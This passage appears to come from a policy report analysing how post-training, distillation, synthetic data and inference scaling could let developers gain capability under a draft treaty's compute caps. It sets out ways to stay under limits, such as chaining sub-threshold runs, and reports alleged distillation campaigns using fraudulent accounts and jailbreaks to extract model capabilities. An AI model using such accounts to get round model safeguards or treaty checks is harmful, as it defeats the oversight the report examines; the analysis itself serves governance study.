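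The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling of an early recipe rose from 52 to 61 percent. Longer rollouts slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. Some methods that looked best in short runs would have fallen behind in long ones, and researchers could see this from the curves before doing a long run. A side that kept working on its methods during a pause could therefore raise the ceiling without using more FLOP, and could use short runs to find out which changes were worth making.

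### How far the base model limits the result

Starting from a better model helped more than most changes to the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues repeated their training on Llama-4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta, it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. If the base model matters this much, a pause in pre-training would limit what post-training can achieve.

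In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically. Training many language models in full would have cost too much, so they used chess. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct solution. They compared 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

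The best predictor of the final score was pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts new data of the kind it trained on. Models with lower loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. This relationship strengthened with more reinforcement learning, as the rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match in order, rose from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP to 0.99 at 10^20. Weak base models therefore did not catch up when given more reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematical text.

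These models are tiny by current standards. If the pattern holds at the frontier, a frozen base model would eventually limit how much its owner could gain from reinforcement learning during a pause. But the base models that exist when a pause begins are the strongest anyone has built, so reinforcement learning would work better on them than on any model a rival could legally train from scratch.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. One test is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning clearly improved the score for a single attempt. The score for 16 attempts barely changed in the larger models, which suggests that they could already find most of the solutions if given several attempts. On the hardest puzzles,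 though, training also raised the probability of correct moves that the earlier model had rated below 5 percent. It made some wrong moves more likely too.

Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, the trained model solved more problems than the base model with one attempt but fewer with 1,024. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, training raised one model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. They also compared how the models solved 240 questions. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers took an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question, though 16 answers are too few to prove that the base model could never have found it.

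Training that only made existing skills more reliable could still matter for a pause, because it could turn a model that is useless for long projects into one that completes most of them. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the task about once in 200 tries. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 61 percent of the time.

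### Whether gains transfer to other tasks

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion, on the same 48,000 math problems. Both improved at math, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it got better at programming but not at every other subject.

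Supervised fine-tuning was riskier than reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 40,000 math solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma then got worse on every test outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some and declined on others. They argue that reinforcement learning strengthens any successful approach the model already uses, whereas fine-tuning pushes it toward the approaches in the examples. Those examples suited the smaller Qwen model better than they suited Gemma.

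The runs lasted only 200 steps, and frontier developers train on a far wider range of tasks. Still, the results suggest that a developer can't count on training in one field to improve a model everywhere, and would need tasks and reliable checks for each ability it wanted. This is only a limited obstacle to AI research, because programming and mathematics are useful for that research and are among the easiest subjects to check automatically. Judging whether a research direction is promising takes much longer and is harder to automate.

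### Gains at the frontier without a better base model

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pre-training loss. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pre-training creates. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he pointed out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which is a drawback if it is used to set a limit.

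Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index to o3's 149. The tests used different settings, so small gaps in score mean little. The similar losses also don't prove that the three Claude models shared one base model.

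OpenAI's earlier releases may be a clearer example. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that post-training alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. If so, a company can keep making major releases for a year and a half without training a new base model. Part of the improvement came from letting the models reason longer before answering, which reinforcement learning taught them to do well.

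A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous writer on AI, reports that OpenAI's rate of improvement on a combined index of benchmark results roughly doubled in 2024, around the time its first reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's rate did the same in late 2025. The writer suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both jumps, while a more common view attributes the later one to AI coding agents that help with development. Either way, each company sped up only once, so it is unclear how long post-training alone could sustain the faster rate.

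Base models are also still improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's published measure of loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Capability scores did not speed up as much, and researchers don't yet agree on why. Developers would probably lose more from a pause in pre-training now than they would have in 2025.

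The proposed limit on loss would slow only the progress that comes from pre-training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the limit as worthwhile but weaker than other ways to slow development, and notes that Pachocki had already acknowledged that it doesn't cover progress outside pre-training. Kaplan warned that a limit on pre-training alone could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which carries safety risks of its own. The draft treaty avoids this problem because it also caps post-training.

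### How much training compute goes to post-training

Developers usually keep their reinforcement learning figures secret, so the evidence is patchy. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all companies were still spending only a small amount on reinforcement learning, in a passage quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. For example, Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model from that time, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of the compute for pre-training.

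The amount of reinforcement-learning compute then rose quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. By 2026, at least one company, the programming-tool maker Cursor, was spending more on post-training than its base model had cost. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports that Cursor increased reinforcement learning 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model while keeping the same base. Cursor's share of spending on post-training may be unusually high because it specializes in programming.

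Signal to Noise estimated in February 2026 that 80 percent of frontier training compute went to post-training. No developer has confirmed a figure that high, and it would be unwise to base a treaty on it. The evidence better supports the conclusion that post-training's share grew from a few percent in early 2025 to a substantial part of the total, and that it differs widely between companies.

Even if post-training took only a small share of a model's training compute, it would far exceed the draft treaty's cap. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post by backslashN, who calls the news bad for agreements based on checking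 compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). If a model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total and post-training accounted for only 10 percent, post-training would still have used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20 times the cap.

### What 10^23 FLOP means in hardware

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A thousand of them would finish a run of 10^23 FLOP in about three days. The 16 chips that the draft would leave unmonitored would take six months.

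Reinforcement learning would usually take longer because generation leaves much of the hardware idle. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. The table compares the 40 percent case with a more typical 10 percent.

| Cluster | Time for 10^23 FLOP at 40% of peak | Time at 10% of peak |
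|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 6 months | 2 years |
| 100 H100s | 29 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 7 hours | 28 hours |

A small hidden cluster is therefore poorly suited to large-scale reinforcement learning. At Epoch AI's range of speeds, 16 H100s would take one to four years to reach the cap. They also have too little memory for ordinary training of a leading open model. They hold 1,280 gigabytes, of which the model's parameters alone would fill about 1,000, and training has to store several more numbers for each parameter. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need much less memory but may achieve less.

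The cap allows more work in a large, monitored data center. DeepSeek's 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero would amount to roughly 2 × 10^22 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP at the same range of speeds. The draft would have required approval for that run but not banned it, even though the run turned an ordinary language model into one of the first open reasoning models. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues used about 5 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the cap. Their early tests of different methods took no more than 4,000 GPU-hours each, or under 10^22 FLOP, so they would not have needed approval.

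The draft would rule out post-training at the scale of today's leading companies but still allow training something like the first wave of reasoning models. The more post-training a side had already done, the less it could gain within the cap. A company that had spent 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning before the pause would see little benefit from another 10^23 on the same tasks, while one with a strong base model and little post-training could gain a great deal.

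### Many runs in succession

Because the cap applies to each run, a developer could try to stay within it by splitting one long run into several shorter ones. This is easy in reinforcement learning because each step starts from the current parameters, so a developer can save the model, end the run and resume later. In the illustrative case above, nine runs of 10,000 GPU-hours, each starting from the previous result, would bring the model to 67 percent, the same as a single run of 90,000 GPU-hours.

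A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 10 percent of peak speed could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP every 12 days. In a year it could complete 31 such runs, for a total of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is close to the total computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, including its pre-training. At 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster could do four times as much.

As a partial safeguard, the draft treaty requires written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so either side could refuse a request that plainly continued an earlier run. But the cap sets no cumulative total at which they would have to refuse, and rivals would probably disagree about which requests were continuations. Developers have ordinary reasons to train a model repeatedly, such as fixing a security flaw or adapting it for a new customer.

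Even this check does not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored H100s at 40 percent of peak speed could finish one in 18 days and then start the next. Ten such runs would give the model 10^23 FLOP of post-training in six months, as much as a single run would, but each would stay below the level that requires approval.

The obvious remedy is to add up all the post-training that a model and its descendants have received since the pause began. The European Union's AI Act already refers to cumulative training compute, although Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that the wording fits reasoning models unless it is read loosely. McCandlish has argued that rules should consider a model's abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research as well as the size of single runs.

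A cumulative limit needs rules about what counts toward it. Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 GPU-hours in all, but their largest run took only 100,000. Counting only the steps that led to the final model would leave out most of a developer's research, while counting every abandoned experiment would use up its allowance on ideas that failed. If branches are counted separately, a developer could get around the limit by training ten copies of a model on ten different skills, then using their outputs to teach all ten skills to one model. The limit is even harder to apply to open models, because thousands of unconnected users may be fine-tuning the same base model.

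The size of the allowance would be just as contentious. If each base model were allowed a total of 10^23 FLOP, 1,000 H100s would use it up in between three days and a few weeks. After that, even repairing the model's safety training would need an exemption.

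## Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation usually takes less compute than reinforcement learning because it trains on good answers that another model has already produced. A rival could use it during a pause to copy abilities that took a far larger training run to create.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

A language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. In the older form of distillation, both models read the same passage, and the student trains on all of the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that after "The bridge was made of", the teacher gives "steel" 60 percent and "stone" 25 percent, while the student gives each 30 percent. The software measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, usually as the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the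 student's. It then adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the gap. Ordinary text shows the student only one continuation, but the teacher's probabilities also show how plausible the alternatives are.

This method requires the teacher's parameters or a service that returns the teacher's probabilities. Commercial services return few or none, but anyone can download an open model and read all of its probabilities.

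The other form of distillation uses only the teacher's text. A developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, throws out those that fail a check, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. This requires only an ordinary customer account. The most useful text is the reasoning that comes before an answer, but leading American companies usually hide or summarize that reasoning. A teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, and the grades can serve as scores for reinforcement learning.

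### How much students gain

The best-known early results come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its first widely used reasoning model. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 training examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had solved, and fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. The table shows five of these models. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

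| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47 percent on AIME, while a distilled model of the same size scored 72.6 percent.

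If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter student would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Even three passes would use less than a quarter of the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty begins to require approval. But the student was already a capable model, which Alibaba had pre-trained on about 18 trillion tokens using roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft would ban a new run of that size. Distillation would take so little compute during a pause only because such base models already exist.

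A student model can gain a lot from much less data. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. It then solved 15 of 30 AIME problems, up from 8. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, a cluster size that the draft would leave unmonitored.

Access to the teacher's probabilities can make distillation even more efficient. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 55 percent on AIME after learning from a teacher's text. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation from probabilities raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. During distillation, the student wrote its own attempts and was corrected at every token using the teacher's probabilities, whereas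 reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt.

These figures mostly concern mathematics, and AIME is so short that one problem changes the score by more than three points. Broad ability is probably harder to copy. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma on a larger model's math solutions, it got worse at everything else they tested. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models but says they cannot reproduce the originals' full capabilities this way.

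*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) finds that distillation beats ordinary pre-training if a teacher already exists or will serve many students, although ordinary pre-training catches up once the student has enough compute. If a developer needs only one student and would first have to train a teacher, training the student directly is better. A pause would favor distillation because every teacher in use at the start would remain available.

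None of DeepSeek's student models outperformed R1 on these tests, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. This kind of distillation spreads a capability without raising the highest level anyone has reached. It can still weaken a pause, because it helps followers catch up and produces models that are much easier to run. The 32-billion-parameter student fits on a single H100, while R1 needs a server with several chips.

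### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model produced, including a teacher's answers. Developers also use models to write textbooks, rephrase web pages and invent programming exercises for pre-training.

Training a model on another model's output can make it worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare material gradually disappeared, and later models produced increasingly repetitive or meaningless text. Other researchers have found that keeping the original human data in the training set largely prevents this.

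Selection can make synthetic data better than a model's typical output. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the example of a reasoning model that keeps writing proofs or programs until some pass a check. The successful ones then go into the next model's training data. In fields without a clear right answer, a developer could have a model write many essays, edit them several times and keep only the best. That works only if the model judges essays well, which is harder to establish than whether a program runs.

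### Repeated amplification and distillation

A developer could repeat this process to advance the frontier. It would let a model work on each problem for a long time (amplification), train a successor to produce the same results more quickly (distillation), and then give the successor the same extra time.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 system for playing the board game Go, is the clearest success. It began with a model that chose moves at random. In each round, the system played 25,000 games against itself, calling the model thousands of times to search through possible moves and replies. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves that the search rated best and the winner of each game. The improved model made the search better in the next round.

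After 36 hours, the system was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after about 40 days, when its rating with search was 5,185. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the model played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055, so search added more than 2,000 points.

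Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the training signal is always correct. Ord is unsure whether the method would improve general language models as much. The gains might level off quickly, each successor might need many more parameters, or the engineering might take years.

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that a language model can outperform a larger model whose solutions it was trained on. In *rStar-Math* (2025), Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft used a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to find the first set of solutions and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. In later rounds, the small model searched for solutions itself, and the researchers trained the next version on the best ones. The small model solved 58.8 percent of the problems on a standard test before this training, and the versions from the four rounds solved 69.6, 73.6, 75.8 and 78.4 percent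 without search. The DeepSeek model scored 75.3 percent, which the small model exceeded from the third round.

The researchers stopped after the fourth round because they were running out of useful problems. Their search had solved about 90 percent of the 747,000 problems in the training set, and the answer key was wrong for 19 of the 20 unsolved problems they checked. Without search, the final model was still weaker than the best systems of the time. The experiment shows that this cycle can make a small model better than its teacher in a subject with checkable answers, but not that the strongest model in the world could keep improving in the same way.

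Reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on the best of its many attempts, may provide better evidence about the frontier. It has brought large gains, but they tend to level off on a fixed set of tasks.

Under the draft treaty, most of the computation in a cycle of generating data and training on it could count as inference. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 100 billion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and its developer then trains it once on the best tenth of those tokens. The training takes only 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the approval level. The developer could then repeat the cycle with the improved model, unless the treaty counted the computation used to generate the data or added successive training runs together.

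### Three ways to count a distilled model

Distillation makes the total compute behind a model hard to define. For example, a student might be trained with 10^23 FLOP on the outputs of a teacher that took 10^26 FLOP to train. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) uses the usual six FLOP per parameter per token for training and two for running a model, plus somewhat more for long passages. If the student has 30 billion parameters, 10^23 FLOP allow one pass through about 560 billion tokens. If the teacher has a trillion parameters, generating those tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11 times as much as training the student.

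| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Result under the draft's limits |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 10^23 | Legal with approval, though an existing model would be at its post-training cap |
| The student's training and the generation of its data | 1.2 × 10^24 | Above the ceiling for new models |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.01 × 10^26 | About 100 times the ceiling |

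Counting only the compute used to train the student is the simplest rule to apply, because the student's developer has all the figures. But it leaves out nearly all the computation that produced the student's ability.

Counting the compute used to generate the data fixes part of this, but the total then depends on choices that have little to do with how capable the student becomes. If the developer makes four passes through a quarter as much text, generation falls to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP and the whole project stays under the ceiling. If it discards three of every four answers, generation rises to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. When the teacher belongs to a different company, neither company can calculate the total alone, because the customer usually doesn't know the teacher's parameter count and the seller doesn't know which answers the customer used.

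Counting the teacher's training would put any student of a frontier model over the limit, even one that learned from a single answer. Companies could no longer make cheaper versions of their own models. Dividing the 10^26 FLOP among all of a teacher's students would be more lenient, but nobody knows in advance how many students there will be. Some developers would also break the rule by accident. DeepSeek said in the 2025 *Nature* version of its R1 paper that web pages in the training data for its V3 model contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

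A similar disagreement has already arisen over training costs. In a September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation of American models, the NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the actual cost of the distilled data.

### The dispute between American and Chinese developers

The public dispute began in January 2025. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had improperly distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said in *Nature* that it had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training V3, the base model for R1.

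In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been targets of distillation, according to Lawfare. Google described one attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

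Anthropic cited mainly technical evidence. It said it had matched account data to particular DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax's activity fitted the timing of its product plans, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek's prompts allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

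Training on all 16 million exchanges would take little compute. If each exchange contained 2,000 useful tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. A student model with 30 billion parameters could make one pass through them with about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's approval level. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, one pass would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of the post-training cap.

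The US government took up the accusations in April. In a memo to federal agencies, Kratsios accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to extract capabilities, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

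In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make its new model, Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Several outside experts called the accusations political or reckless and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The dates make it implausible that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable 5's answers, but they don't rule out a last round of fine-tuning on those answers, since a thousand H100s could complete the 6 × 10^21 FLOP run above in about four hours.

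In the September advisory, the agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. They said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used, but some of the dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain some of the other models that seem too recent, but not Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the period the advisory gives.

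China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. It called distillation a neutral, common technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chen and Li, writing in the state-run Global Times, added that the advisory contained no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The two governments agree that distillation is a legitimate technique but disagree about whether these companies used it improperly.

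Anthropic then accused Moonshot of passing nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, showing the customers Claude's answers, and keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. It accused DeepSeek of similar conduct. According to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese article on the allegations, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek had not replied. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, said that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its models but objects to others doing so without permission.

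It is hard to tell how much Chinese developers depend on American models. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an unnamed industry source said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. But Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, in the same month. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size.

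### The same conduct during a pause

Suppose both countries have stopped large training runs and an American company still sells access to its best model, as the pause allows. A Chinese developer collects 16 million of its answers and fine-tunes an existing model on them with 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer has used data from a permitted service to move closer to the American company, and neither side has exceeded a FLOP limit.

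The American side might reasonably feel cheated. It agreed to stop on the understanding that its rival would stop too, and it has lost part of its lead and can't rebuild it. The Chinese side could answer that the world's most capable model is no more capable than before, and that American companies distill their own models all the time. A ban on distilling a rival's models would mainly restrict whichever side was behind. Extending the ban to all distillation would treat both sides equally, but would also stop companies from making small, cheap models for ordinary customers.

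Using fraudulent accounts to distill a model today mainly breaches a company's terms of service, and a pause would not automatically make it a breach of obligations between states. Fraudulent accounts would still suggest that the developer using them had something to hide. Distilling an open model involves no such deception. DeepSeek explicitly permits others to train on R1's outputs, so an American company that did so during a pause would gain capability with DeepSeek's consent.

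The leading side could also protect itself without accusing anyone of defection by closing suspicious accounts or hiding more of its models' reasoning. The September advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could backfire during a pause if the altered answers reached a rival's safety testers, who might conclude that the company was concealing what its model could do.

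Passing requests to a rival's model would create a different misunderstanding. If Moonshot's service returned Claude's answers, a test of Kimi would partly measure Claude. American monitors could see a sudden jump in Kimi's scores and suspect a secret training run, even though Moonshot had not trained anything.

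## Inference-time computation

A developer can also improve a model's results without more training, by letting it work longer, make more attempts or use better tools. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no limit on running existing models, so a rival could openly do more of this during a pause.

### Getting more from a fixed model

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the model can break up a problem, notice a mistake and try another approach. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that on some science and math tests, reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute.

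Each further gain in accuracy takes more compute than the last. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a common pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If ten times as many tokens lift a score from 50 to 60 percent, reaching 70 percent takes another tenfold increase, or 100 times the original amount.

Another method is to have the model attempt the same problem many times and then select an answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

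1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time therefore has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, but a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason, such as a fact it never learned. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem in one half of a set and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its average success rate is still 5 percent, but with 50 attempts at each problem it will solve only about half the set.

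The developer also needs a way to recognize the right answer among the 50. A proof checker can do this for a formal proof, and a good set of tests can usually do it for a program. The benefit falls quickly if the check is less reliable. If a check passes every right answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones, only 51 percent of the answers that pass will be right, and making more attempts doesn't change that share. Without a check, the developer can take the most common answer, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

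Developers also write software that turns a model into an agent, letting it run code, search the web, keep notes and hand parts of a task to other copies of itself. A failed test can show the model an error in its program that further reasoning might not have revealed. *The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, gives the example of a cybersecurity agent built on a modest model. The model alone scores below the level that would cause concern, but with tools it can search a target for weaknesses, try out attacks and look up newly disclosed flaws.

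Combining these methods multiplies the computation they use. An agent that takes 50 steps, reasons ten times as long as usual at each step and attempts the whole task 20 times uses 10,000 times as much computation as a single short answer. Over a model's lifetime, inference can easily use more computation than training. A model with 30 billion parameters that took 10^24 FLOP to train uses the same amount again to generate about 17 trillion tokens.

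### Ord's argument about training thresholds

Limits on training compute rest on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do. In February 2025, Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that inference scaling could undermine such limits. Earlier studies had suggested that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. Ord used this range to propose a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pre-training compute.

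By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP (10^(24 + 0.7 × 4)), which Ord rounds to 10^27. The table applies the rule to a model at the draft treaty's ceiling and to one trained with 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest models that would exist when a pause began.

| Increase in inference | Equivalent training for a 10^24 FLOP model | Equivalent training for a 10^26 FLOP model |
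|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 100 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 1,000 times | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 10,000 times | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^28 |

Ord was writing about laws that use a threshold to select models for extra scrutiny. In a pause, the strongest existing models, which would remain in use, may matter more. If the rule held, a laboratory that ran its 10^26 FLOP model with 100 times the usual inference would get results that would otherwise require a training run 25 times larger.

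Nobody could use 100 times as much inference on every task, because the same chips could then handle only 1 percent as many tasks. But a government might need excellent results on only a few problems, such as finding flaws in a rival's networks. Ord suggests that a user with a few important tasks could increase inference by a factor of up to 100,000. A rival that tested the model at ordinary settings would not learn what it could do with that much inference.

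Ord acknowledged that the rule can't hold indefinitely, because many methods reach a plateau where further inference adds nothing. A model of GPT-4's generation might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. Ord expected laboratories to raise these plateaus, and cited OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But o3 was also a better model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra inference achieved on its own.

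The October 2025 revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) makes the weaker claim that inference scaling complicates training thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean governments should abandon them. Models with more training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still come from the largest training runs.

Caparelli Piochi takes a stronger view and cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. This is only weak evidence that inference replaced training, because both models reason at length and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute. DeepSeek may have had an efficient training method.

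### Evidence from benchmark runs

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on published benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow at the institute that drafted the treaty, with Barnett as mentor, so it isn't a fully independent check on the treaty's thresholds.

The data combine scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main comparisons use four tests: GPQA Diamond, AIME, a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the runs by training compute and by the number of tokens the model generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

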